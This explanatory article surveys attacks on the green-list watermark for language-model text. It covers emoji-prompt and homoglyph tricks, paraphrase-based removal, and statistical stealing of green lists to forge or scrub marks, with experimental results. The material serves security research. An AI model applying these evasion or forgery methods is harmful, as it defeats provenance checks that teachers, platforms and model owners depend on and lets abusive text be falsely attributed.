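# Attacks on John Kirchenbauer's green-list watermark: removal, forgery and stealing

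## How the green-list watermark works and what an attacker can aim at

A watermark for a language model is a statistical pattern in the text the model writes. Readers do not notice it, but someone with the right software can test for it and judge whether the text came from that model. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Maryland, proposed one of the simplest and most studied designs, which favours a hidden, constantly changing part of the vocabulary as the model writes. Nearly all attacks on this design aim to change the score that the detector computes from a text.

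### Marking the text

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

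The watermark acts just before each token is drawn. In the basic version, the software puts the previous token through a hash function, a fixed recipe that turns any input into a random-looking number. That number seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary in two. A share γ (gamma) of the tokens, say half, goes on a "green list", and the rest form the "red list". The software makes a new split for every token. The lists look random, but anyone who knows the recipe can rebuild them from the text, without access to the model. An operator who wants to keep the lists private mixes a secret key into the hash.

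Kirchenbauer and colleagues give two ways of favouring green tokens. The hard rule never lets the model pick a red token. This makes the watermark very strong but some of the text very bad. For example, "Obama" almost always follows "Barack", but the rule would forbid it half the time. The soft rule adds a constant δ (delta), the bias, to the logit of each green token and leaves the red logits unchanged. Because the softmax exponentiates the logits, this multiplies a green token's odds against any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2.

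How much difference that makes depends on entropy, which is how much freedom the model has in choosing the next token. If thousands of tokens are equally likely and half of them are green, the chance of drawing a green one rises from 50% to 88%. If a single red token has a probability of 99%, it is still chosen about 93% of the time, even when every other token is green. The soft rule therefore puts the mark where the model has freedom and mostly leaves alone the choices that the context determines. Low-entropy text, such as code or a memorised passage, hardly carries the mark at all.

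### Testing for the mark

The detector rebuilds the split at each position and counts the green tokens. Someone who writes without knowing the lists will still hit green with about a share γ of the tokens, by luck. The score measures how far the count lies above that:

z = (green count − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens tested. The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count. For long unmarked texts, z roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a detector that flags every text with z above 4 should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 of them.

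Such a strict threshold is useful when watermarked documents are rare. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a platform that screens a million documents, of which one in a thousand carries a watermark. A detector that catches 90% of the marked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would turn up about 900 real cases and 999 false ones. With a false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the false alarms would fall to about 30.

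The theoretical false-positive rate assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the others, and repetition breaks this assumption. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name gains a green token each time, even if it isn't watermarked. In a follow-up paper, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) measured a false-positive rate slightly above the predicted one. Counting each repeated word pair only once largely removed the gap.

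The original experiments used OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ at 0.5, δ at 2 and passages of about 200 tokens. About 100 of those tokens would be green by chance, and the detection threshold is just above 128. Watermarked passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages. With δ at 1, it caught 76.7%. Most of the misses were low-entropy passages. In one, the model reproduced a sports interview almost word for word, and the watermarked text scored −1.13, slightly below the score expected by chance.

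### How many edits it takes

In a worked example from the original paper, a marked text of 1,000 tokens is generated under the hard rule with γ = 0.5, so every token is green and z is about 31.6. An attacker who knows the lists then changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn two tokens red, because the attacker can pick a red token that also seeds a split in which the next token is red. At most 400 tokens become red, which leaves 600 green. The score is then 2 × (600 − 500) / √1000, or about 6.3, and the detector still flags the text with great confidence.

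By the same formula, 219 such edits are enough to evade detection, because they leave 562 green tokens and a z of about 3.9, just under the threshold. Removing the entire surplus takes 250 edits, a quarter of the text.

An attacker who cannot see the lists needs about twice as many edits as one who can. A blind replacement has even odds of being red, and so does the token after it, so each blind edit removes one green token on average, while an informed edit removes two. After 200 blind edits, about 800 tokens are still green and z is near 19. To bring z below 4, the blind attacker would have to change about 437 tokens, nearly every second one in the text.

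The example somewhat overstates the watermark's strength, because text under the soft rule starts with fewer green tokens. An average 200-token passage from the OPT experiment would drop below the threshold after roughly 53 blind edits, about a quarter of its tokens. Under the hard rule, a passage of that length would need about 72. Neither figure accounts for the attacker's need to keep the text coherent.

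### Which tokens determine the list

In the scheme described so far, the green list depends only on the preceding token and the key, if there is one. Designers have since tried other seeding rules. The choice of rule determines how many lists there are for an attacker to learn and how many positions a single edit disturbs.

Unigram, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, is the extreme case because it ignores the context. The key fixes one green list, so the same tokens are green at every position of every text. Changing a word affects only that word's colour, which makes the watermark hard to remove by editing, but an attacker has only one list to discover.

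LeftHash is the Maryland group's name for seeding the green list from the tokens to the left. The basic form uses only the previous token, so each token in the vocabulary has its own list. An observer can still learn something about these lists by collecting the tokens that follow a common word and noting which appear less often than expected.

The sum rule uses a wider context. In the version that *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) attacks, the software adds up values for the three preceding tokens and seeds the split with the total. The order of the three doesn't matter, but replacing any one of them produces a new list, so one edit can affect the watermark at its own position and the next three. A wider context hides the rules better but makes the watermark easier to damage by editing.

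SelfHash is an attempt to get the secrecy without so much of the fragility. Its seed is

min{H(context tokens), H(candidate)} · key · H(candidate)

where H is the hash function and the candidate is the token under consideration for the next position. The software hashes the candidate and each of the three tokens before it, and keeps the smallest of the four numbers. It multiplies that number by the secret key and by the candidate's own hash. The product seeds a split of the vocabulary, and the candidate counts as green if it falls on the green side of the split that it helped to make. Every candidate thus gets a split of its own, and the software has to run the whole procedure for each. To save time, the Maryland implementation checks only the 40 tokens with the highest logits.

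Taking the minimum protects the mark because only one of the four tokens supplies the smallest hash. If someone edits one of the three context tokens, the seed more often than not stays the same. The Maryland papers say this rule has a context width of 4 because they count the candidate, while Jovanović and colleagues call it 3 plus "self-seeding". Researchers came to regard this version as the most promising of the family, though Jovanović and colleagues later stole its lists as well.

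### What attackers want

An attacker may want to lower or raise the detector's score. In scrubbing, the attacker lowers it by rewriting a watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it, while keeping the meaning. This harms people who rely on the detector, such as a teacher checking essays or a website filtering out fake reviews.

Spoofing raises the detector's score so that a text is attributed to the watermarked model even though the model didn't write it. The model's owner can then be blamed for abusive text. Some watermarks also encode a customer's identity, which could let a forger incriminate a particular customer. If forgeries become common, a positive result becomes weak evidence that the model wrote the text.

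A forger has to raise a text's green-token count to the detection threshold, while an attacker removing the watermark has to bring it below. With γ at 0.25, a 200-token text has about 50 green tokens by chance and crosses the threshold at 75, or 37.5%. A 1,000-token text crosses it at 305, or 30.5%, which is closer to the 25% expected by chance. Longer texts are therefore easier to forge per token and harder to scrub.

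In a stealing attack, the attacker sends many prompts to the watermarked model and uses the replies to estimate which tokens are green in which contexts, without ever recovering the key. The attacker can then use this estimate to steer another language model towards green tokens (spoofing) or away from them (scrubbing). Earlier researchers had mostly seen stealing as a route to forgery, but Jovanović and colleagues pointed out that it also helps with removal. In the 1,000-token example, stealing moves an attacker from the blind case towards the informed one.

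### What attackers have

As is usual in security research, Jovanović and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the whole design except the key, and has an ordinary open model to write or paraphrase with. The attacker's other access varies.

To steal the watermark, an attacker needs at least the watermarked model's outputs, which any paying customer can get. Samples of the same model's unwatermarked text also help, because the attacker is looking for words that appear more often with the watermark than without it. For several commercial models, people collected such samples before the companies introduced any watermark. An attacker without them can substitute text from another model.

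An attacker who can query a detector that returns only yes or no can check whether a forgery or paraphrase has worked and try again if it hasn't. If the detector returns the z-score, the attacker can swap a single token, resubmit the text and see which way the score moves, which exposes the lists more or less directly. Jovanović and colleagues excluded z-score access for this reason, and ran their main experiments in the hardest setting, with no detector and no unmarked samples.

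An attacker who holds the key needs none of this. In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe how such an attacker could run a paraphrasing model that subtracts δ from the green logits instead of adding it, adjusting along the way until exactly a share γ of the tokens is green and the score is zero. The same goes for a watermark with public rules, an option the original paper allowed so that anyone could run the detector.

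### Who uses it

As of late 2026, no big public chatbot is known to use the green-list scheme. Several now mark their text in other ways, partly because EU rules have required marking since August 2. About 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice, so a smaller service could be using the green-list scheme without many people noticing.

Google has marked text from Gemini with its own method, SynthID-Text, since 2024, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of the same method for new Claude models. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday explain in *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) that SynthID-Text, unlike the green-list watermark, adds nothing to the logits. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's own distribution, gives each a pseudorandom value that depends on the key and the preceding tokens, and runs a knockout tournament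 in which the higher value advances. The detector averages these values over the text.

OpenAI began introducing its watermark, textGrain, in October, starting with users in the EU, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). textGrain is closer to the green-list scheme because it uses a key to split the vocabulary into blocks. However, *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) classes it as unbiased, meaning that each token keeps the probability the model gave it when averaged over the keyed randomness. Attack success rates measured on green lists can't be assumed to hold for either method without new experiments.

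The levels of access still apply. Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still cannot test a text for Claude's watermark. OpenAI is opening its detector to researchers first. An outsider today therefore mostly has outputs and no detector. Anthropic has promised a public detection service, and how much it reveals to an attacker will depend on whether it returns a verdict or a score.

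## Removing the watermark without knowing its rules: emoji prompts, substitutions and paraphrasing

An attacker can weaken the watermark without knowing the green lists. A token's colour depends on the token and its context, so changing either one makes the colour random again.

### Deleting emojis

The easiest attack changes only the context of each word. In January 2023 Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer, pointed out that a user can ask the model to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis. Under the basic rule, the emoji before each word seeded that word's green list. Once the emojis are gone, the detector uses the previous word as the seed and builds a different list. The model's words are unchanged, but only a share γ of them now count as green. An average 200-token passage from the original OPT experiment would fall from about 160 green tokens to about 100, and its z-score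 from 8.4 to roughly zero.

How much the emoji attack weakens the watermark depends on the seeding rule. Even under the basic rule, words made of several tokens keep part of the watermark, because their later fragments still follow the same token after the emojis are deleted. Under Unigram, deleting the emojis doesn't change the colours of the remaining words. SelfHash falls in between. If each word is one token and the emojis vary, the smallest hash stays the same for about one word in three, which leaves about a third of the original z-score.

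Kirchenbauer and colleagues called prompts of this kind the strongest attacks they knew of. However, they illustrated them on ChatGPT, which didn't carry their watermark, so they showed that a model will follow such prompts but didn't measure how much the prompts weaken detection. The user also has to pay for the extra tokens, the emojis take up room in the model's context, and the model has to follow the odd rule without writing worse. That was difficult in 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT wrote noticeably worse if told to swap letters throughout its answer. It is probably easier for more capable models.

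Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed defending against this by training the model to refuse such requests, as companies already do for other malicious prompts. But the attack works with any predictable change to the output that the user can reverse, not just emojis, so the training has to cover an open-ended range of requests, some of which look like harmless games.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

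Character attacks change how text is split into tokens. Many letters have look-alikes elsewhere in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. A Cyrillic "і" looks like a Latin "i", but the tokenizer treats them as different characters. In an example from the original paper, replacing the "i" and "s" in "Lighthouse" with Cyrillic look-alikes turns the word from two tokens into nine. The model need not have chosen any of the nine, and the last one also seeds the wrong green list for the next word. Zero-width characters have a similar effect and are invisible. Changing a line break to a space can also alter how the tokenizer splits the following word, although most words in an ordinary sentence aren't vulnerable to this.

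Character changes have a better remedy than emoji prompts. Before checking for the watermark, the detector can replace look-alike characters with standard letters and strip invisible ones, which restores the original tokens. This doesn't undo misspellings, but an attacker would have to misspell so many words to remove the watermark that the text would look bad.

Normalising the submitted text cannot fix one version, which works like the emoji attack. The user asks the model to write with the Cyrillic letter from the start, then changes it back to the Latin one. The submitted text has no Cyrillic letter left to normalise, but the green lists used during generation depended on tokens that contained it, so the detector rebuilds the wrong lists.

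### Replacing words

Replacing a word changes the token at that position and the seed for the next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues automated this with T5-Large, a language model about a third the size of the one that generated the marked text. Their program hid a random word, used T5 to fill the gap, and accepted the result if it differed from the original, repeating this until it had replaced a set share of the text. They ran the attack on 500 passages of about 200 tokens, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2.

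They measured the result by AUC, the area under the curve that plots detections against false alarms. AUC is the chance that a random marked text scores higher than a random unmarked one, so it is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing. Replacing 10% of the tokens lowered the AUC by only 0.01. Replacing 30% removed much more of the watermark, but it also made the passages much less fluent, tripling their perplexity (a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text).

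This fits the estimate of about 53 blind edits for an average passage of this length, because the smaller budget allowed only 20 edits and the larger one 60. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from replacing 10% of the words in green-list texts averaging 360 tokens. Only 8.6% of the texts then escaped a detector set to a 0.1% false-positive rate, including any that it would have missed anyway. Blind word replacement is a poor attack because it damages the text about as fast as it weakens the watermark.

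### Why paraphrases leave traces

A paraphraser rewrites whole sentences, so it can change most of the tokens and their contexts while keeping the text fluent. In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that this usually weakens the watermark without removing it. Paraphrases reuse names, technical terms and stock phrases, and a long word often contains several tokens. Any token that survives with its context keeps its colour. An attacker who doesn't know the rules would have to avoid every such fragment to be sure of removing the watermark.

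Their second point is that any remaining surplus becomes detectable if there is enough text. Suppose that each token is green with probability γ(1 + ε) instead of γ, where ε (epsilon) is the relative excess left after the paraphrase. Putting this into the z-score formula and solving for the length gives

T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

With γ = 0.25 and ε = 0.2, 30% of the tokens are green instead of 25%. Reaching a z-score of 4 then takes 16 × 0.75 / (0.04 × 0.25) = 1,200 tokens. Because ε is squared, a paraphraser that halves it quadruples the required length to 4,800 tokens.

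The formula gives the length at which the *average* text reaches the threshold, so about half of the texts that long will still escape detection. To catch nearly all of them, the average needs to be about two standard deviations higher, at a z-score of 6, which takes 2,700 tokens. If the paraphrase leaves no excess of green tokens, no length is enough. The argument therefore works well for a long report, or many posts from one account, but is of little use for a single product review.

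### The 2023 paraphrase tests

The Maryland group tested this by paraphrasing watermarked texts with GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, and DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model that lets the user choose how much to change the wording and the order. The texts came from LLaMA-7B and were watermarked with one token of context, γ at 0.25 and δ at 2. Before paraphrasing, the AUC was above 0.999. Afterwards, it stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts that had started with 600.

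GPT-3.5 also tended to summarise, cutting the 600-token texts to about 300 tokens, while DIPPER left about 500. The researchers tried several prompts to make it keep the length or avoid the original word pairs, but none solved the problem. Summarising helps the attacker because it removes marked fragments and leaves the detector with less text.

Pasting watermarked passages into a longer human text dilutes the watermark without rewriting it. If a quarter of the document is watermarked, the surplus of green tokens is the same as in the watermarked passages alone, but the standard deviation doubles, so the z-score halves. Kirchenbauer's group responded with WinMax, a test that finds the stretch of text with the highest z-score. It did better than the standard test when only a tenth of the document was watermarked. Searching many stretches produces more high scores by chance, so the detection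 threshold has to be higher.

People were better at removing the watermark than either machine. Fourteen graduate students rewrote watermarked passages to escape detection, and the best performers won gift certificates. They preserved the meaning well, according to an automatic similarity measure. The detector still identified their writing after about 800 tokens on average. It detected two of the students after about 250 tokens, and it never detected one of them in the text submitted.

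This result came from conditions that favored detection. The researchers used a δ of 4, which multiplies a green token's odds by about 55 instead of 7.4, and chose passages with starting z-scores above 9. They also pooled each student's rewritten passages. By the formula, reaching the threshold at 800 tokens takes about 24% more green tokens than expected by chance. A single 250-token passage with the same excess would score only about 2.2, so a teacher checking one short essay would usually have missed the watermark.

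Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote that sufficiently motivated people can break the watermark, for example with the emoji attack. They saw its main use in tracking text from users who aren't trying to hide anything.

### The MarkSec benchmark

Later results look much worse for the watermark. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran five removal attacks on six watermarks, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of 100 prompts. They set each detector to target a 1% false-positive rate but didn't measure the actual rate on separate test texts.

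They report two success rates. The first is the share of detected texts the detector no longer flags after the attack. The second counts only rewrites that also score at least 3 out of 5 for quality from Prometheus, a language model trained to grade text, and divides them by all the texts, including those the detector missed from the start. The second rate is more useful because an attacker can always remove a watermark by ruining the text.

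The table gives both rates for the green-list watermark on prompts from C4, a large collection of web pages. In each cell, the first number is the share of detected texts that lost the mark, and the second is the share of all texts that lost it and passed the quality check.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewriting by a language model | 67% / 57% | 88% / 72% | 82% / 78% |
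| DIPPER | 78% / 63% | 75% / 61% | 88% / 71% |
| SIRA | 82% / 42% | 91% / 74% | 89% / 44% |
| Random-walk rewriting | 61% / 35% | 62% / 26% | 81% / 39% |
| Score-aware editing | 46% / 26% | 68% / 33% | not tested |

Plain rewriting asks an ordinary language model to paraphrase the text. SIRA uses a second model to find the spans most likely to carry the watermark and rewrites only those. It removes the watermark most often, but for two of the three models, nearly half of its successes no longer count when text quality is also considered. Score-aware editing does worst, even though it is the only attack that needs the watermarked model's token probabilities.

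Plain rewriting did about as well on the other two sets of prompts, removing the green-list mark from 69% to 99% of detected texts. One weakness is that a model, not people, scored the quality. The researchers screened the 26,096 outputs from all the watermarks and attacks for empty, repetitive or unrelated text and found 254 such outputs. Discarding them reduced the number of successful attacks by only 20.

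### Why the numbers look so different

Much of the gap between the 2023 and 2026 results comes from how the two groups measured success, though paraphrasers probably also improved.

AUC covers every possible threshold, including those no school or website could use because they would flag a large share of innocent writers. If the scores of unmarked and paraphrased texts follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUC of 0.85 means that a detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches only about 20% of the paraphrases. If the paraphrased texts' scores have twice the spread of the unmarked texts' scores, which is plausible because some paraphrases copy far more than others, the detector catches about 50%. In MarkSec, 12% to 33% of the texts detected beforehand were still detectable after plain rewriting. The Maryland results for 200 tokens were therefore already compatible with removal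 on nearly the scale found in MarkSec.

Li and colleagues capped the plain rewrites at 256 tokens, and the Maryland detector was also weakest on texts that short. They didn't test longer texts, so their results don't contradict the claim that detection recovers there.

The watermark's settings explain less of the gap. The paper doesn't list them for the results above, but it reports the same 63% for DIPPER on Llama in a separate comparison with one token of context, γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. If the results above used those settings, the bias and context width matched the Maryland machine tests. In that comparison, lowering γ to 0.25 reduced DIPPER's success only to 59%. Widening the context to three tokens instead raised it to 80%, since each changed word then alters more green lists. Hashing can make a large difference, but it probably doesn't account for this gap.

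The type of model may explain a little more. Li and colleagues watermarked models tuned to follow instructions, while the Maryland group's machine tests used an untuned one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a tuned version of LLaMA carried a weaker mark, probably because its word choices were more predictable. In MarkSec, plain rewriting removed the mark 6 to 11 percentage points more often from the tuned version of Qwen2.5 than from the untuned one, but this is weak evidence because the difference reversed when the researchers left out the chat formatting.

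### Whether any watermark could survive

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that the problem extends beyond green lists. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the text substantially worse. They proved that, under certain assumptions, no strong watermark exists, even if its key stays secret.

The attacker starts with a marked answer and makes a small random change, keeping it if the answer is still as good and undoing it otherwise. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the prompt. A detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of those answers, because flagging more would mean wrongly flagging text by people who never used the model. The final text is therefore very likely to pass.

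The proof assumes the attacker has two tools. One judges whether a text is a good answer to the prompt, and the other makes small changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality. Neither has to be as capable as the marked model, since judging or adjusting an answer is easier than writing one. A more doubtful assumption is that these small changes can lead from the original to a nearly random good answer in reasonable time. Swapping phrases, for example, may never turn one essay into another with a different structure. The proof also assumes that many good answers exist, so it barely applies to short factual replies, though these hardly carry a watermark anyway. The attacker's final text may also say something different from the original, which matters more to someone who wants to keep a particular essay than to someone who wants any passable one.

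The random-walk attack in MarkSec is a practical version of this procedure, limited to 200 steps. It removed the green-list mark from 61% to 81% of detected texts, but only 26% to 39% of all texts both lost the mark and passed the quality check. A single plain rewrite did better on both measures and takes less computation. The proof applies when the attacker has enough steps and a good judge of quality.

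### How good the paraphraser has to be

The original paper assumed that attackers had only models "much weaker" than the marked one, so paraphrasing would lower the text's quality. Anyone with an equally good model would use that model instead of the marked one. The Maryland group dropped this assumption in its follow-up, which used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase text from the weaker LLaMA-7B.

Milis and colleagues tested the case the assumption was meant to cover, in which the paraphraser is smaller than the marked model. They had Qwen2.5-3B, which anyone can download, rewrite green-list texts from the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family. After one plain rewrite, 90.1% of the texts escaped detection at a 0.1% false-positive rate, which is stricter than MarkSec's 1%. That figure again includes texts the detector would have missed without an attack. Access to a detector that answers only yes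 or no added little, raising the figure to 96.1%.

A 3-billion-parameter model is less than half the size of a 7-billion-parameter one, but the gap between a small open model and the best commercial systems is far larger. A larger gap should not make the watermark harder to remove, since removal depends on how many fragments survive and not on which model produced them. It may well make the quality of the original harder to keep, but neither Milis and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this.

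Training can also make a small paraphraser better at removing watermarks. Milis and colleagues describe work by Diaa and colleagues (2025), who knew the watermarking methods but not the keys. They watermarked text with their own key and trained open-weight paraphrasers to prefer rewrites that escaped detection. The trained models evaded every watermark they were tested on, with negligible loss of quality and without querying a detector. They also worked on watermarks that weren't used in training.

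## Stealing the green lists from the model's outputs

Blind editing wastes many of its changes and can't forge the watermark. To do better, an attacker has to estimate the green lists from the model's outputs.

### The first forgery

In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues forged the basic version of the watermark, in which the previous token alone determines the green list. According to *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Sadasivan's group counted which words followed each of 181 common English words in the marked model's output. If "house" followed "the" unusually often, it was probably on the green list for "the". They then used these counts to write a passage by hand that the detector classified as the model's work.

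This method was hard to scale because a person had to write each forgery. Jovanović and colleagues found that its way of querying, designed for a small model that only continues a text, didn't work on chat models. The method also relied on the one-token context. When Zhang and colleagues automated it and tested it on a green-list watermark with a wider context, the AUC was between 0.40 and 0.51, so the forgeries scored no higher than ordinary text.

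### Turning counts into scores

Jovanović and colleagues built the first automatic attack that worked in realistic conditions. Their main target was SelfHash, which hashes the candidate token and the three tokens before it and uses the smallest hash.

The attacker first sends the watermarked model 30,000 prompts taken from news-like web pages and saves the answers, which are up to 800 tokens long. The attacker then counts how often each token follows the three before it, ignoring the order of those three because it doesn't affect the seed.

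A high count is weak evidence by itself that a token is green, because some words are common in anyone's writing. The attacker also needs a base distribution, which is how often the same tokens follow one another without the watermark. The attacker gets this by sending the same prompts to an ordinary open model and counting the tokens in its answers the same way.

The program divides each token's frequency in the marked text by its frequency in the base text. If the ratio is below 1, the score is 0. Otherwise, the program caps the ratio at 2 and divides it by 2. Suppose that three words each follow a certain context 2% of the time in the base text:

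- A word that follows it 6% of the time in the marked text has a ratio of 3, capped at 2, so its score is 1.
- A word that follows it 3% of the time has a ratio of 1.5 and a score of 0.75.
- A word that follows it 1% of the time is rarer than in the base text, so its score is 0.

The cap stops an extreme ratio based on a few occurrences from dominating. The score is only a rough measure of confidence that a token is green. For example, a token that is equally common in both texts still scores 0.5, although nothing suggests that the watermark favours it.

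The open model uses some words more often than the marked model does, and the attacker could mistake these for green words. In practice, forgery worked about as well with an open model's text as with unmarked text from the marked model itself.

### Filling the gaps with partial contexts

Most three-token contexts are too rare to give reliable counts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences, while 30,000 answers of at most 800 tokens contain no more than 24 million positions. Real language uses only a tiny part of those sequences, but a forger will still often encounter contexts that barely occur in the collected text. Where the counts are too low to trust, the program sets the score to 0, which means there is no evidence either way.

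An attacker can get round this by exploiting SelfHash's minimum rule. Suppose "the" has a very small hash. Whenever it is one of the three preceding tokens, it almost always supplies the minimum, so a given candidate keeps the same colour whatever the other two tokens are. The attacker can then pool all the contexts that contain "the", which gives far more data than any one three-token context.

The attacker also has to work out which token decides the colours. If "the" decides them in a context that also contains "old", the scores for contexts with both words will be closer to the scores for "the" alone than to those for "old" alone. The program makes this comparison for every pair and looks for a token whose scores are the closer match in both of its comparisons.

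Sometimes the candidate itself has the smallest hash, so its colour doesn't depend on the context. If it is green, it appears more often throughout the marked text. A word's overall frequency is therefore a third, weak clue. The final score is a weighted average of the three clues, with the most weight on the full context.

### Using the scores to forge and to remove

To forge the watermark, the attacker asks an open model to answer a prompt and raises each token's logit in proportion to its score, which imitates the watermark's bias. To remove the watermark, the attacker runs a paraphraser on the marked text and lowers the logits of high-scoring tokens. Neither attack needs further queries to the marked model, so one collection of answers is enough for any number of texts.

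The estimates don't have to be very accurate. The forgeries in the experiments averaged about 450 tokens, and γ was 0.25. A text of that length has about 112 green tokens by chance, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flags it if it has at least 141, or 31%. The median forgeries in the main tests had z-scores between about 6 and 9, so only around 37% to 43% of their tokens were green.

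### How well forgery worked

Jovanović and colleagues used LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters as the watermarked models and Mistral-7B as the main attacking model. Each forgery had to answer a given prompt, and the test prompts didn't overlap with those used for stealing. A forgery counted as a success only if the detector flagged it at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and GPT-4 gave it at least 6.5 out of 10 for style, consistency and accuracy.

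On writing prompts and book reports, 80% to 86% of the forgeries against SelfHash succeeded. The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and about 10,000 queries gave nearly the same results. If the attacker could also query a yes-or-no detector and keep the best of five attempts, the success rate rose to 99% or more.

In a test at a stricter false-positive rate of 1 in a million, leaving out the partial contexts cut the success rate from about 80% to under 50%.

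The attack also succeeded on 83% to 87% of harmful requests. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model refused all of these requests when asked directly, while Mistral-7B refused only 4%. Although the attacker had learned the lists from harmless answers, they could still put the watermark on text that the marked model would have refused to write. In another test, the attacker used DIPPER to add the watermark to existing texts while paraphrasing them, and at least 74% of these attempts succeeded.

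The experiments used a δ of 4, twice the more common setting, which favoured the attacker. A higher δ makes the watermark stronger and easier to detect, but it also distorts the word frequencies more, and the attacker measures those distortions.

### What stealing does for removal

Jovanović and colleagues tested removal on long texts, where earlier work had found the watermark hardest to remove. The original texts averaged more than 1,000 tokens. A paraphrase counted as a success only if the detector missed it at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 and it scored at least 0.7 on an automatic measure of how closely its meaning matched the original.

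DIPPER succeeded against SelfHash in 0% to 3% of cases on its own and in 76% to 90% with the stolen scores. Without the scores, running DIPPER five times succeeded in at most 32% of cases, and paraphrasing with ChatGPT in at most 20%. In one example, a story about a playground game initially had a z-score of 29.9. DIPPER alone lowered it to 6.9, still far above the threshold, while DIPPER with the stolen scores lowered it to 0.84.

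These results challenge Kirchenbauer and colleagues' view that choosing a context width means trading resistance to forgery against resistance to removal. The table gives Jovanović and colleagues' success rates, with Mistral-7B as the forger and DIPPER as the paraphraser.

| Seeding rule | Forgery | Removal by DIPPER alone | Removal with stolen scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (no context) | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
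| Previous token only | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum of three tokens | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

The first two columns of results mostly fit the trade-off. The sum rule is the hardest to forge, partly because all three tokens affect the seed, so partial contexts reveal little. It is also by far the easiest to remove by ordinary paraphrasing. Under the trade-off, the other three rules should be easier to forge but harder to remove. The last column shows that they also lose most of their resistance to removal once an attacker has stolen the lists, which the trade-off does not account for.

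Jovanović and colleagues concluded that resistance to forgery and resistance to removal aren't at odds. That goes a little too far, because the sum rule still resists forgery best and removal worst. But good results against ordinary paraphrasers don't make up for green lists that are easy to steal.

### Other ways to steal the watermark

Other attacks need different kinds of access. Li and colleagues describe four in their MarkSec benchmark, and two more papers appeared in 2026.

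| Method | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-aware substitution | The original prompt and fresh queries to the marked model | The likely colours of candidate words |
| Mixed-integer programming | A collection of marked and ordinary texts | An explicit green list |
| De-Mark | Fresh queries that return token probabilities | The favoured tokens and possibly settings such as the bias |
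| B4 | Marked texts and their prompts | A model that imitates the marked output |
| Adaptive stealing | 10,000 marked texts and ordinary texts for comparison | Eight sets of scores, based on different guesses about the rule |
| RLSpoofer | 100 texts, each with a rewrite by the marked model | A paraphraser that adds the watermark, but no lists |

Colour-aware substitution prompts the marked model to choose between words, infers their colours from its choices and replaces green words with red ones. It is slow, taking about 40 to 46 hours for 100 texts in MarkSec. Mixed-integer programming represents each token's unknown colour as 0 or 1 and searches for the assignment that best fits the collected texts. It suits Unigram, which has only one list to find. De-Mark measures the model's preferences directly, so it can be very accurate, but only for the contexts it has queried.

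Adaptive stealing drops the assumption that the attacker knows the seeding rule. Zhang and colleagues consider all eight combinations of the three preceding tokens that might affect the green list, including none of them. They compute scores for each combination and choose among them again at every token. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector accepted 36% to 48% of their forgeries, compared with 6% to 19% for their version of the earlier attack. Both attacks used the same 10,000 texts and a δ of 2.

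For this comparison, Zhang and colleagues tested a rule in which one of the preceding tokens determines the list. They left out SelfHash because generating 200 tokens with it took more than 300 seconds on their hardware. Partial contexts made the earlier attack less effective against the rule they tested, so they ran the attack with full contexts only. They also didn't discard badly written forgeries.

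An attacker still does better by knowing the rule than by adapting to it. Forgeries reached an AUC of about 0.99 when the researchers counted only the position that determined the green list, compared with 0.86 to 0.91 for adaptive stealing against the same watermarks. An attacker who knows the whole design except the key would have little use for the adaptive method.

*RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to paraphrase in the marked model's style, without estimating the green lists. The training rewards keeping the meaning and choosing words that a reference model assigns a higher probability when given the marked rewrite, especially where many other words would fit. On a green-list watermark with a one-token context and a δ of 3, 52% to 58% of the paraphrases were detected as watermarked and kept the meaning.

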